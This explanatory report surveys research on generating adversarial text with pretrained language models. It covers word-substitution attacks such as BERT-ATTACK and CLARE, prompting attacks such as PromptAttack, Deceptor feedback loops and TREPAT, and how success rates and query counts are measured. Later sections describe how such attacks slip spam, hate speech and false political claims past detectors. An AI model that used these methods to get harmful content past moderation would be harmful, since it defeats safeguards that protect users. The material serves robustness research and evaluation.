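# Do pretrained language models need fine-tuning to generate effective adversarial text?

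## What adversarial text is, and what counts as fine-tuning

Adversarial text is text altered so that a model gets it wrong but a human reader still takes it to mean the same thing. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example using a sentiment classifier (a model that sorts text into positive and negative). The classifier labels the film comment "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" changes the label to negative with 100% confidence, though a human reader wouldn't think the reviewer liked the acting any less.

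Researchers search for adversarial sentences, mostly automatically, to find a model's weaknesses, and some add these sentences to the model's training data to make it more robust. Since around 2020, many attack programs have used a pretrained language model, which has already learned the patterns of ordinary text from a very large collection, to propose the new wording. Published answers on whether that language model first needs training in how to attack are hard to compare, because researchers use "fine-tuning" for several different things and measure success in several different ways.

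### Two conditions, and a stand-in for the second

*Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (Lei, Cao and colleagues, 2022) defines adversarial text for classifiers. The victim model, meaning the model under attack, is a classifier $F$ that correctly gives a text $x$ the label $y$, so $F(x) = y$. An altered text $x'$ is adversarial if $F(x') \neq y$ but a human would still label it $y$.

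A program can check whether the victim's output is wrong with one query, meaning one submission of a candidate text to the victim. Judging whether the label is preserved takes a person, and paying people to read every candidate an attack generates would be too expensive, so attacks use an automatic similarity score instead. *TextFool* (Jin, Jin and colleagues), an early draft of the attack behind the "spotless" example, requires that $S(x', x) \geq \epsilon$, where $S$ is the similarity score and $\epsilon$ is a threshold. The score usually compares numerical summaries of the two sentences.

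Automatic checks let some bad examples through. Lei and colleagues show a negative restaurant review complaining that the quality of the food "has really plummeted". An earlier attack called CLARE changed "plummeted" to "soared", the victim model switched its label to "positive", and the attack counted as a success. But the sentence now says the opposite of what it said before, so the victim hardly made a mistake, although the rest of the review still complains about watery chowder. Most reported success rates count any text that fools the victim and passes the automatic checks, so human judges are needed to tell how often such examples get through.

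### How three kinds of model produce text

Morris and colleagues divide an attack into a goal, a set of constraints, a transformation that proposes changes, and a search method that selects which changes to try. The pretrained language model normally proposes the changes, and the kinds it can propose depend on how it generates text.

A masked language model fills in hidden words. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained one on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, replaced most of these with a mask symbol, and had the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. For each position, the model gives a probability to every token in a vocabulary of about 30,000. An attack program can therefore hide "perfect", take the most likely replacements and try each one on the victim. But the training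 doesn't favour synonyms, and "terrible" fits in front of "performance by the actor" about as well as "spotless" does. CLARE draws its words from masked language models, which partly explains "soared".

A sequence-to-sequence model reads one text and writes another. An encoder processes the whole input, and a decoder writes the output token by token, basing each token on the input and the output so far. Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BART*, trained such a model to restore damaged text. Sometimes they replaced a stretch of words with a single mask symbol, so the model also had to predict how many words were missing. T5, introduced in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), learned from a similar task but writes out only the missing pieces. For example, the training procedure removes "for inviting" and "last" from "Thank you for inviting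 me to your party last week", and the model has to output both pieces with markers showing where each belongs. This training suits attacks that blank out a phrase and replace it with a different one, perhaps a longer one. Lei and colleagues used BART and T5 for this without further training.

A T5 model pretrained only on gap-filling needs tuning, for instance on pairs of paraphrases, before it can rewrite a whole sentence. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) points out that such a model has never been given ordinary input without gap markers or trained to output an ordinary sentence.

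An instruction-following model usually starts as a left-to-right model like GPT, which predicts each token from the tokens before it and can keep writing for as long as needed. Its developers then tune it on instructions paired with good answers, often with human ratings as well. After that, a user can describe a task in plain words, such as rewording a review without changing its meaning, and can add that the last three attempts didn't work. These requests change the model's behaviour but not its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

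### Four levels of training

The attacker model is the language model that writes the adversarial text. By the time it goes to work it may have had any of the following:

- General pretraining only. It can restore or continue ordinary text, like the BART model that fills in phrases for Lei and colleagues.
- Tuning for another task, such as paraphrasing, changing the style of a text or following instructions. It can rewrite on demand, but nobody has shown it an attack.
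- Training on adversarial examples collected elsewhere. It learns from pairs of texts, an original and an altered version that has already fooled some model, much as a translation system learns from pairs of sentences.
- Training against a particular victim. It proposes changes, the victim's responses score them, and the weights shift towards whatever lowered the victim's confidence, usually by reinforcement learning.

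When researchers write that an attack needs "no fine-tuning", they usually mean that the attacker has had only general pretraining or tuning for another task. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) say that an earlier attack used a style-transfer model without fine-tuning it, although the model had clearly been tuned to transfer style. In one comparison, they also label their own baseline, a T5 model already tuned to paraphrase, "untrained". Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, use the same word for a BERT model with only general pretraining. In the rest of this report, an "untrained" attacker likewise means a pretrained model with no attack training, where attack training is any update of the attacker's weights on adversarial examples or on a victim's responses.

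Some cases are hard to classify. The largest experiments in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* included labelled tasks such as translation in pretraining, so "general pretraining only" doesn't describe every T5 model that people download. Chen and colleagues adjust only about 0.6 million of their attacker's 109.5 million weights, roughly half a percent, but this is still attack training because the adjustment is based on the victim's responses.

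An attack is harder to classify when a model other than the attacker is trained. Lei and colleagues used a BART model that counts as an untrained attacker by any standard. But they filtered its proposals with a second model, tuned separately on the texts of each class, to remove phrases typical of the wrong label. The attack as a whole therefore needed some training and labelled data.

### What the attacker can see

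*Learning to Attack* (Zang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) classifies attacks by how much the attacker can see of the victim model. An attacker with full access can compute gradients, which show how a slight change to each part of the input would change the output. With less access, the attacker sees the probability of every label or only the predicted label, and a blind attacker sees no output.

Many papers use coarser names for the attacker's access. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) uses "white-box" for full access, "gray-box" for partial knowledge and "black-box" for queries only. Roth and colleagues note that their attack, which needs only the victim model's confidence, is gray-box or black-box depending on the definition. Because definitions vary, it's safer to state what the victim model returns to the attacker.

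Probabilities are worth a lot because they make failures informative. If a candidate cuts the victim's confidence in the correct label from 99% to 60%, the attack has failed so far, but the change is worth keeping and building on. Trying many candidates on the victim and building on the ones that come closest is test-time search. A common opening move is to delete each word $w$ in turn and record the drop

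$$I(w) = F_y(x) - F_y(x \setminus w),$$

where $F_y$ is the victim's probability for the correct label, and then to attack the words with the largest drops. If the victim returns only labels, a fall from 99% to 51% looks exactly like no change.

Chen and colleagues tested attacks on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from the other. Several labels-only attacks left the classifier right on 1.3% of texts after 1,000 queries each. Their own trained attacker, which uses the classifier's probabilities, left it right on 2.0% after an average of 13. They warn that the comparison is not like-for-like, and the gap in queries partly reflects the budgets that the labels-only attacks had. Still, the gap is so large that comparing two attacks can tell us about training only if both have the same access to the classifier.

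Training an attacker also relies on the victim's probabilities, since a drop in probability is a far better training signal than repeated, identical failures. For victims that return only labels, Zang and colleagues first train the attacker against a surrogate model, which they can query freely and whose probabilities they can see, and then use what the attacker learned against the real victim. This approach depends on transfer, which means success against a victim that was not used to make the text or train the attacker.

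### Counting success

Suppose an attack runs on $n$ texts. The attack success rate is the share of them for which it finds at least one working candidate:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{texts with at least one candidate that fools the victim and passes the checks}}{n}$$

Post-attack accuracy looks at the same thing from the victim's side, so lower means a stronger attack:

$$A_{\text{post}} = \frac{\text{texts the victim still labels correctly after the attack}}{\text{all texts in the test}}$$

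If the victim model's original accuracy is $A_0$ and the attack skips texts the model already misclassifies, its accuracy after the attack is $A_{\text{post}} = A_0(1 - \text{ASR})$. For example, Jin and colleagues' attack reduced a film-review classifier's accuracy from 89.8% to 0.3%, which matches the 99.7% attack success rate they report.

Papers usually report an attack's efficiency as average queries, $\bar{q} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i q_i$, where $q_i$ is the number of times the attack queried the victim about text $i$. This measure can mislead comparisons between trained and untrained attackers. Chen and colleagues, like the earlier work they compare against, count only the queries made during the attack and exclude those made during training, because training can use offline models that take few resources to query. That may be fair for their purposes, but the reported query counts omit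 much of the resources that training requires.

The number of candidates allowed per text matters even more. If each candidate has an independent chance $p$ of working, then $K$ candidates give a text a chance of

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

of yielding at least one success. Take two imaginary attackers that both succeed on 5% of texts when allowed a single try. Attacker A has a 5% chance on every text. Attacker B has a 10% chance on half the texts and no chance on the rest.

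| Candidates per text | Success rate, attacker A | Success rate, attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 48 | 91% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The table includes 48 because Roth and colleagues allow that many candidates. With more tries and no training, attacker A goes from almost always failing to almost always succeeding, while attacker B levels off at a success rate of one half. Real attacks level off too. Lei and colleagues report that the success rate rises with the number of candidates and then flattens from about 500 onwards. The formula is only a guide, since real candidates are seldom independent. Forty-eight near-copies of one sentence help much less than 48 separate tries, and a search that builds on its near misses can do better than the formula predicts.

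In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found this problem in published work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat model to answer requests it should refuse. One study reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it counted the best of 392 responses per prompt for its own method and a single response for the rival. A method that succeeds on 1% of tries would score 98% if the best of 392 were counted. Comparing a trained attacker given 48 tries with an untrained one given a single try would be equally meaningless.

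An attack's success rate also depends on which changes the rules allow. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, point out that a text of $W$ words with $T$ possible substitutes for each has $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered versions. For 20 words and 10 substitutes that is about $7 \times 10^{20}$, so every attack tries only a tiny fraction of them, and looser rules let it find more successes. They ran the same greedy search against the same BERT classifier of film reviews under three sets of rules, each with its own source of substitute words and its own checks. The success rates were 20.6%, 59.4% and 78.6%, with no training of the attacker between runs.

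### Three questions in one

"Do pretrained models need fine-tuning to attack well?" combines three questions that need different evidence. The easiest to answer is whether attack training is necessary for any success. A single attacker without that training that reliably fools a competent victim model, without changing the text's correct label, is enough to show that it isn't.

Testing whether training raises success requires comparing the same model before and after training, on the same victim, with the same allowed candidates and the same checks. Training can raise success without being necessary for it. On SNLI, the victim classified 5.7% of texts correctly when attacked by Chen and colleagues' untrained BERT attacker and 2.0% when attacked by the trained one, so training improved an attacker that already did very well without it.

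Whether training is worthwhile depends on how many texts someone wants to attack. In that same test, the trained attacker used 13 queries per text and the untrained one used 18. If training took 50,000 queries (an invented figure), saving five queries per text would make up for it only after 10,000 texts. Training may also save no queries at all. On one part of MNLI, a similar dataset with more varied sentences, the trained attacker used 15 queries per text and the untrained one used 14, so any benefit from training there has to come from successfully attacking more texts.

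## Attacks that use pretrained models as they are, with a search

In 2020, three research groups built attacks around masked language models trained only to fill gaps in ordinary text. On most datasets, these attacks made good classifiers misclassify most of the texts attacked.

Many earlier attacks replaced words with synonyms from a fixed source. One of these is TextFooler, which *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presented as a strong baseline. Most of the later papers use it for comparison. But a list of synonyms doesn't account for the rest of the sentence. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor", where a synonym source may offer "broke" for "poor". A masked language model uses the whole sentence, so it is more likely to offer "terrible".

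### BERT-ATTACK step by step

In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) used a copy of BERT with only its general pretraining to attack classifiers they had made by fine-tuning BERT.

The attack first ranks words by how much the victim model's score for the correct label drops when each is replaced with a mask symbol, rather than deleted as is usual. It then targets only a fixed percentage of words from the top of the ranking, so most of the text stays the same.

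BERT then proposes replacements. The obvious method is to mask the word and let BERT fill the gap, but if "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well. BERT-ATTACK therefore leaves the word visible and takes BERT's $K$ most likely tokens for that position, which tend to be closer in meaning. This is also cheap, because one run of BERT gives proposals for every position in the text. The program discards very common words such as "the" and, for sentiment tasks, uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, since BERT doesn't distinguish them from synonyms. (Rare words that BERT splits into pieces need an extra step, which combines proposals for the pieces and keeps the most natural combinations.)

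Finally, the program tries the proposals on the victim. If one changes the label, the attack stops. Otherwise the program keeps the replacement that lowered the victim's score the most and moves on to the next word in the ranking. This search is greedy, meaning that it makes the best choice available at each step and never revisits earlier ones.

Here is how the attack might go on a seven-word film review, with invented confidence values.

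| Text sent to the victim | Confidence in "positive" | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| A charming film with a clever script | 97% | Records the starting point |
| The same, with "charming" hidden | 70% | Ranks "charming" first |
| The same, with "clever" hidden | 82% | Ranks "clever" second |
| The same, with each other word hidden in turn | 94–97% | Leaves these words alone |
| A delightful film with a clever script | 98% | Rejects "delightful" |
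| A lovely film with a clever script | 96% | Tries the next proposal |
| A quaint film with a clever script | 74% | Keeps "quaint" |
| A quaint film with a witty script | 75% | Rejects "witty" |
| A quaint film with a smart script | 71% | Tries the next proposal |
| A quaint film with a crafty script | 38% | Stops, because the label is now "negative" |

The final sentence is still praise, though slightly odd. The attack used 14 queries: one for the original, seven to rank the words and six to try replacements. Only the queries to the victim, not BERT's proposals, showed that "quaint" and "crafty" would work better than "lovely" and "witty".

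Li, Ma and colleagues ran the attack on about 1,000 texts from each dataset. Each example in SNLI and MNLI pairs a premise with a hypothesis that may follow from it, and the attack altered one or the other.

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news articles | 885 | 97.8% | 15.5% | 1.1% | 1,558 |
| Yelp reviews | 157 | 95.6% | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 |
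| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| AG News topics | 43 | 94.2% | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |
| SNLI, hypothesis | 8 | 89.4% | 7.4% | 12.4% | 16 |
| SNLI, premise | 18 | 89.4% | 16.1% | 9.3% | 30 |
| MNLI, hypothesis | 11 | 85.1% | 7.9% | 8.8% | 19 |
| MNLI, premise | 21 | 85.1% | 11.9% | 7.9% | 44 |

TextFooler lowered accuracy about as much as BERT-ATTACK in several of these tests, but it changed more words and made more queries. On Yelp, it cut the classifier's accuracy to 6.6% by changing 12.8% of the words and making 743 queries. On SNLI hypotheses, it did better than BERT-ATTACK, cutting accuracy to 4.0%. So the language model mainly made the attack less noticeable and reduced the number of queries it needed.

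These numbers would mean little if the edits had changed the texts' correct labels. To check, human annotators labelled 100 original and 100 altered texts from each of two datasets. For film reviews, their accuracy fell only from 91% to 85%, while the same kind of edit cut the classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4%. The evidence is weaker for MNLI, where the annotators' accuracy fell from 90% to 70%.

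The attack worked just as well on an LSTM, an older type of network that isn't built on BERT, as on victims that started from BERT's pretrained weights. It cut the LSTM's accuracy on Yelp from 96.0% to 1.1%, which suggests that the attack doesn't depend on shared weights. Garg and Ramakrishnan even suspect that shared weights make it less effective, because words that BERT predicts for a given place may have little effect on a classifier built on BERT.

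### Inserting, merging and replacing whole phrases

BERT-ATTACK can only replace words. BAE, the attack by Garg and Ramakrishnan, can also insert a new word next to an important one. It masks the position, takes BERT's 50 most likely words for it, and discards those that push a sentence-similarity score below 0.8. A replacement must also have the same part of speech as the original word. Against a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews, using only replacements lowered accuracy from 95% to 31%, using only insertions lowered it to 25%, and doing both at the same position lowered it to 12%. The attack was much weaker on a dataset of subjective and objective sentences, where the strongest version lowered accuracy only to 58.5%.

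*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces CLARE, which adds a third kind of edit, merging two neighbouring words into one. It uses a smaller version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Unlike BERT-ATTACK, which chooses the words to attack before looking for replacements, CLARE first finds the best word to fill in for each possible edit and then ranks the complete edits by their effect on the victim. It succeeded on 79.7% of Yelp reviews and 79.1% of AG News texts.

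CLARE is slightly weaker evidence about untrained attackers than the other two, because its paper doesn't explain what it means by saying that the researchers "fine-tune CLARE on training data". This might mean choosing thresholds or further training RoBERTa on ordinary reviews and news, neither of which would count as attack training. The paper's description of the algorithm also includes no step that updates the attacker's weights.

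In the same test on AG News, CLARE's paper reports a success rate of 63.4% for BERT-ATTACK. BERT-ATTACK's own figures for that dataset imply about 89%, and a 2022 paper that used it as a baseline reports 49.7%. All three tests targeted BERT classifiers with an accuracy of 94% or 95%, but the papers applied different checks to the altered texts. The results for this one attack differ by almost 40 points, which is more than most of the improvements these papers claim, so only comparisons within a single paper are very informative.

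*ValCAT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses T5, a sequence-to-sequence model, to replace or insert whole phrases. It hides each run of one to three words in turn to find which most affect the victim model's output. Then it puts a single mask in place of an important run, or just in front of it, and T5 fills the mask with a phrase of variable length, up to two words longer than the original. The search is greedy, as in BERT-ATTACK. The paper describes no attack training, and its code loads a standard T5 model by default.

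On Yelp, ValCAT succeeded on 93.1% of reviews against 79.5% for BERT-ATTACK, and on AG News it succeeded on 62.6% against 49.7%. Its texts were also more fluent by the usual automatic measure, perplexity, which is higher when a language model (here GPT-2) predicts a text less well. The original Yelp reviews scored 71, ValCAT's versions 82 and BERT-ATTACK's 163. The full attack needed more queries, 673 per review compared with 449. However, a reduced version that replaces only single words, each with a phrase of any length, beat BERT-ATTACK on both success rate and number of queries, succeeding on 87.9% of reviews with 340 queries each.

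### Rewriting the whole sentence

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, used STRAP, a style-transfer model built from GPT-2, instead of editing text word by word. STRAP's developers had trained one part to turn stylised text into plain paraphrases and other parts to turn those paraphrases back into particular styles. Qi and colleagues picked five styles: Shakespeare, tweets, the Bible, Romantic poetry and song lyrics. All this training was for style transfer rather than attacks, so STRAP counts as an untrained attacker.

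The attack rewrites a text in each style and queries the victim about every rewrite. If none works, it changes the random seed and produces new ones, up to 50 queries. In one example, a positive review describes a documentary about hell houses as "an eye-opener". The victim still labeled four of the rewrites positive, but it labeled the tweet version, which begins "This eye-opener is for anyone who has no idea about", negative.

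| Dataset | BERT | ALBERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film review sentences) | 91.5% | 95.5% | 96.2% |
| AG News topics | 58.4% | 80.7% | 89.5% |
| Hate speech | 51.3% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

These are success rates against three victim models. Qi and colleagues guess that hate speech was harder to attack because the classifiers rely on particular abusive words, which are hard to remove by paraphrasing.

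The attack draws new rewrites until one works, without building on those that came close, so it needs only the victim model's predicted label. If the rewrites were independent, a 5% chance of success on each would be enough to produce the 91.5% success rate on SST-2 within 50 tries.

However, annotators checked 200 of the successful SST-2 texts and judged that only 49.5% still had the original sentiment, so many of the successes weren't real. If that share holds for the BERT victim, the true success rate there is about 45%, rather than 91.5%. Even at that rate, the result shows that a paraphraser without attack training can fool a good classifier.

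Attacks can also combine rewriting with guided search. *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (2024) describes a later attack that uses style transfer to widen the range of texts an optimisation algorithm can search.

### Why a search can stand in for training

It may seem odd that a model with no knowledge of attacks can write effective ones. CLARE's rule for choosing a replacement word makes the reason fairly clear. The attack first collects the acceptable words for a masked position:

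$$Z = \{\, z : p_{\text{LM}}(z \mid \text{context}) > k \ \text{ and } \ S(x_z, x) > \ell \,\}$$

Here $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the language model's probability for the word $z$, $x_z$ is the text with $z$ filled in, $S$ is the similarity score, and $k$ and $\ell$ are thresholds. It then picks

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z \in Z} F_y(x_z),$$

the acceptable word that leaves the victim least confident in the correct label $y$. The language model appears only in the first formula, where it limits the search to natural wording. The victim appears only in the second, where it determines which natural wording does the most damage. Nothing in the language model has to point towards the victim's mistakes, because the search measures that directly for each candidate.

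Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the attack without the language model's limit by drawing 200 random words for each position and keeping only the similarity check. On AG News, success rose from 79.1% to 95.7%, but perplexity nearly doubled, from 86 to 163, and added grammar errors rose from 0.17 to 0.71 per text. The language model therefore made the attack worse at fooling the classifier, but kept its text closer to what people might plausibly write.

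If the other half of the explanation is right, a better search should raise success with the same language model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) provide a good test in *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack*. They kept CLARE's language model, three kinds of edit and thresholds, and attacked the same classifiers on the same 1,000 texts per dataset. But they replaced the greedy search with a beam search, which keeps the ten best partial attacks at every step. A replacement that looks second-best at one step can therefore still lead to a successful attack after further edits.

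Liu and colleagues also changed how the search scores candidates when there are three or more labels. CLARE favors edits that leave the correct label with a lower probability, while they favor edits that leave it with a smaller lead over the next most likely label. Suppose one edit leaves the victim model with probabilities of 45% for the correct label and 28% and 27% for the others, while another leaves 48%, 42% and 10%. CLARE ranks the first edit higher. Liu and colleagues rank the second higher because it is closer to changing the prediction, with the correct label leading by 6 points instead of 17.

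| Dataset | CLARE's search | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 79.7% | 99.2% |
| AG News | 79.1% | 87.7% |
| MNLI | 88.1% | 98.3% |
| QNLI (question and answer pairs) | 83.8% | 92.6% |

The two attacks also had different limits on the number of edits, so the new search may not account for the whole gain. But widening the beam from one to ten raised the new attack's success rate by as much as 17.6 points on AG News. On Yelp, the share of words changed fell from 10.3% to 4.9%, so the extra successes didn't come from heavier editing.

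### Where the approach runs into trouble

Getting this feedback takes many queries. BERT-ATTACK uses about one query per word to rank the words before trying any replacements, which accounts for more than half of the 1,558 queries it needed for an average fake-news article. On the same articles, TextFooler used 4,403 queries, and an older attack based on a genetic algorithm, which creates new candidates from the best earlier ones, used 28,508. Beam search also adds queries, because it has to score possible edits to ten texts at each step instead of one. This is manageable for anyone attacking their own classifier, but an outsider who sends thousands of near-identical articles to an online service may well be noticed or blocked, which is roughly why Qi and colleagues stopped at 50.

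The method also depends heavily on the victim's confidence values. With labels alone, the ranking step gives almost every word the same importance. In an experiment with BERT-ATTACK on MNLI, the victim's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 7.9% with the normal ranking, to 20.2% when the program attacked words in random order, and to 27.2% when it started with the least important words. The attack was therefore still strong with a bad ranking. But the program could still use confidence values to choose among replacements, so a real label-only attack would be weakened more than this. Drawing many complete rewrites, as in the style-transfer attack, avoids the problem but can't build on near misses.

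The most serious problem is that the replacement words can change the meaning of the text. Garg and Ramakrishnan note that BERT may well propose "bad" for "good" in "the food was good". The search makes this worse, because a word that reverses the meaning is usually the quickest way to change the victim model's label, so the search will tend to pick it if the filters miss it.

Antonym dictionaries catch "bad" but not subtler reversals. One of CLARE's published successes turns reassurance into a mild complaint by changing a diner's remark that a new server "did not impact our service at all" to "did not enhance our service". T5 has a similar weakness in ValCAT because its input doesn't include the words it is replacing. In one example, air that "tasted like molten metal" becomes air that "tasted nothing like air", which is fluent but no longer mentions metal. More pretraining of the same kind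 wouldn't obviously help, because these phrases already fit their contexts well.

### What the demonstrations leave open

Even after allowing for attacks that changed a review's meaning, the film-review results still show that attack training isn't necessary. This conclusion applies to the victim models in these papers, which were mostly classifiers with around 100 million weights, and which the attacker could query freely.

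None of these experiments measures how much attack training would have added, because none runs the same attacker before and after such training. Tuning the attacker was already an option at the time, since *Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attacks on Categorical Sequence Classifiers* (2020) combined sampling from a masked language model with adjusting its weights. But comparing that attack's results with BERT-ATTACK's would not isolate the effect of training, because the two attacks also differ in other ways.

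The gap between an untrained attacker's score and 100% is also a poor estimate of what training could add. CLARE reached 79.7% on Yelp, and Liu and colleagues gained almost all of the remaining 20 points without attack training. If a trained attacker had reached 99% and its developers had compared it only with CLARE, they could easily have credited training with an improvement that a better search also delivers.

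## Attacks by prompting large language models

An instruction-following model can do work that BERT-based attacks leave to a program, such as choosing which words to change. Since 2023, researchers have used such models, without training them for the task, to attack other large language models, small fine-tuned classifiers, and fact-checking systems that search the web.

### PromptAttack and the models that outgrew it

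*An LLM can Fool Itself* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2023) introduced PromptAttack, which prompts a language model to write adversarial text against itself. The prompt contains the original text with its correct label, the goal of getting a different label without changing the meaning, and one kind of small edit to make. The nine kinds of edit range from typos and synonyms to paraphrasing the sentence or adding a meaningless social-media handle. The same model then classifies the edited text.

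The strongest version tries all nine edits on each text and includes five examples of the edit in the prompt. These examples show what a typo or a paraphrase looks like, and they don't come from successful attacks. A filter removes texts with a low BERTScore, which measures similarity using BERT's numerical representations of words. For the smaller edits, it also removes texts with more than 15% of the words changed.

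In the conference version, Xu, Kong and colleagues (2024) report that PromptAttack succeeded against GPT-3.5 on 75.2% of film-review sentences and on an average of 48.3% of texts across six tests. If the nine tries were independent, a success rate of about 7% on each would produce that average. Texts from AdvGLUE, an existing adversarial collection written to fool BERT-like models rather than GPT-3.5, succeeded 25.5% of the time. PromptAttack took only about two seconds per text.

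In one successful attack, adding a smiley to a negative review made GPT-3.5 label it positive. Including five examples in the prompt raised the average success rate against GPT-3.5 from 42.5% to 48.3%, but lowered it from 50.8% to 40.1% against the smallest Llama 2 model. That model tended to copy the arrows between the examples into its own sentences. A model can therefore fail as an attacker because it is bad at following the request, which has little to do with whether it was trained to attack.

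By 2025 the method had almost stopped working. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested its strongest version against GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, with the filters switched off to maximize its chance of success. Across five datasets, it succeeded on at most 1.2% of texts, and in most tests on none.

Sultana and colleagues attribute this to newer models being harder to mislead with small changes. That is probably a large part of it, but the tasks had changed too. PromptAttack's best result was on film-review sentences, some of which are already ambivalent. The 2025 tests used spam, hateful tweets, severely toxic comments and blatantly false political claims, and a typo does little to disguise any of these. Neither study ran the old attack on the old tasks with the new models, so it's hard to tell how much each change contributed.

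### Adding feedback

The same 2025 study introduced two attacks that use feedback from the victim. In Static Deceptor, the attacker model rewrites the text, the victim labels it, and another copy of the attacker model scores its similarity to the original from 1 to 10. If the label hasn't changed or the similarity is too low, the attacker gets a fixed message identifying the problem and tries again, for up to eight rounds.

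Dynamic Deceptor adds two steps to each round. One copy of the model explains why the text got its label, for example because it contains a phrase typical of spam. Another copy turns the explanation into instructions for rewriting the text, and the attacker follows them. Both attacks need only the label the victim model assigns, not its confidence.

| Dataset | GPT-4o, static | GPT-4o, dynamic | Llama-3-70B, static | Llama-3-70B, dynamic |
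|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 25.3% | 51.5% | 74.0% | 63.5% |
| Other spam | 44.1% | 47.4% | 75.4% | 61.3% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 92.0% | 96.8% | 89.7% | 98.9% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% | 86.0% |
| False political claims | 63.1% | 65.5% | 100% | 100% |

In these tests, the attacker and the victim were the same model. GPT-4o could also attack Llama-3-70B, and the dynamic loop succeeded on 48% to 93% of texts, so the attacker doesn't need to share the victim's weights. The adversarial texts also fooled some classifiers not used in the attack.

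With GPT-4o, the static loop cost $0.015 per input and the dynamic loop cost $0.070, almost five times as much. The dynamic loop did much better on only one dataset, the spam text messages, where it succeeded on 51 of 99 messages compared with 25 for the static loop. If the average prices apply there, each extra success cost about 21 cents. On the other four datasets, the gain was between zero and five percentage points, which is only a few texts in most of these tests. Both loops ran for the same number of rounds, so the comparison didn't control for cost. A static loop with four or five times as many rounds might have done as well.

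On Llama-3-70B, the static loop's apparent advantage over the dynamic one on spam is misleading. Sultana and colleagues read the texts and found that many of the static loop's "successes" were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of them, though Llama-3-70B had scored them as very similar. They recommend GPT-4o as the judge instead.

BERTScore, which PromptAttack's filter relied on, can rate sentences with opposite meanings as highly similar, which is a good reason to use a language model to judge similarity instead. For example, BERTScore gives 0.96 out of 1 to a pair of sentences in which one calls a project a complete success and the other calls it a complete failure. GPT-4o gives the same pair 1 out of 10.

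But a better similarity judge doesn't guarantee that the original label is still correct after rewriting. In one published example, an offensive tweet was rewritten under instructions to remove the offensive language, and the new version refers to "this person" instead of using a slur. A classifier that no longer labels the tweet offensive may well be right. In another, a false claim that a congressman was responsible for a loan guarantee became a claim that he supported it, which might be true. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that the rewritten hate speech and toxic comments were less aggressive, and that spam often lost its links and phone numbers. The 97% on hateful tweets is therefore probably the least reliable number in the table. The spam results are more convincing, since a sender could put the links back.

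### Breaking rewrites into small edits

Another way to keep the meaning is to use only part of what the model writes. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) did this with an attack called TREPAT, described in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*. They noticed that the model's full rewrites usually contain many changes, while one or two may be enough to fool the victim model.

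TREPAT first splits the text into sentences or long phrases, because small models tend to drop information when they rewrite longer passages. A model with one to nine billion parameters then produces several rewrites of each piece, usually in a more formal or less formal style. The prompt doesn't mention a classifier or an attack.

Next, the program compares each rewrite with the original and separates out the changes. For example, the model turned "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" into "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". This gives three edits:

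- "rise of" becomes "surge in"
- "is resulting in" becomes "has caused"
- "discontent" becomes "unease"

Combinations of these three edits can produce seven altered sentences, and the victim may misclassify one that changes only "discontent". The program discards very large edits and those that only add or delete words. It then runs a beam search over the rest, keeping the five versions that most reduce the victim's confidence in the correct label. If the search runs out of edits, the language model rewrites the best version so far and the process starts again.

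Przybyła and colleagues compared this full version with a simple one that sends the raw rewrites to the victim. They allowed only 50 queries per text because they estimate that social media sites let a user post 10 to 100 times a day. The table gives the results against a fine-tuned BERT classifier. Similarity is an automatic score from 0 to 1 for the successful texts.

| Task | Average words | Success, simple | Success, full | Success, BERT-ATTACK | Similarity, simple | Similarity, full |
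|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 56.3% | 38.7% | 34.6% | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 64.4% | 44.4% | 30.9% | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Rumours | 320 | 17.1% | 14.2% | 5.3% | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 | 30.0% | 18.5% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.94 |

They ran the same tests on three other victims, including a classifier built on a language model with seven billion weights. In all 16 combinations of task and victim, the simple version flipped more labels and the full version stayed closer to the original text. The trade-off was largest for propaganda against the seven-billion-weight classifier, where the simple version succeeded on 74.8% of texts with a similarity of 0.41, and the full version on 39.2% with a similarity of 0.72.

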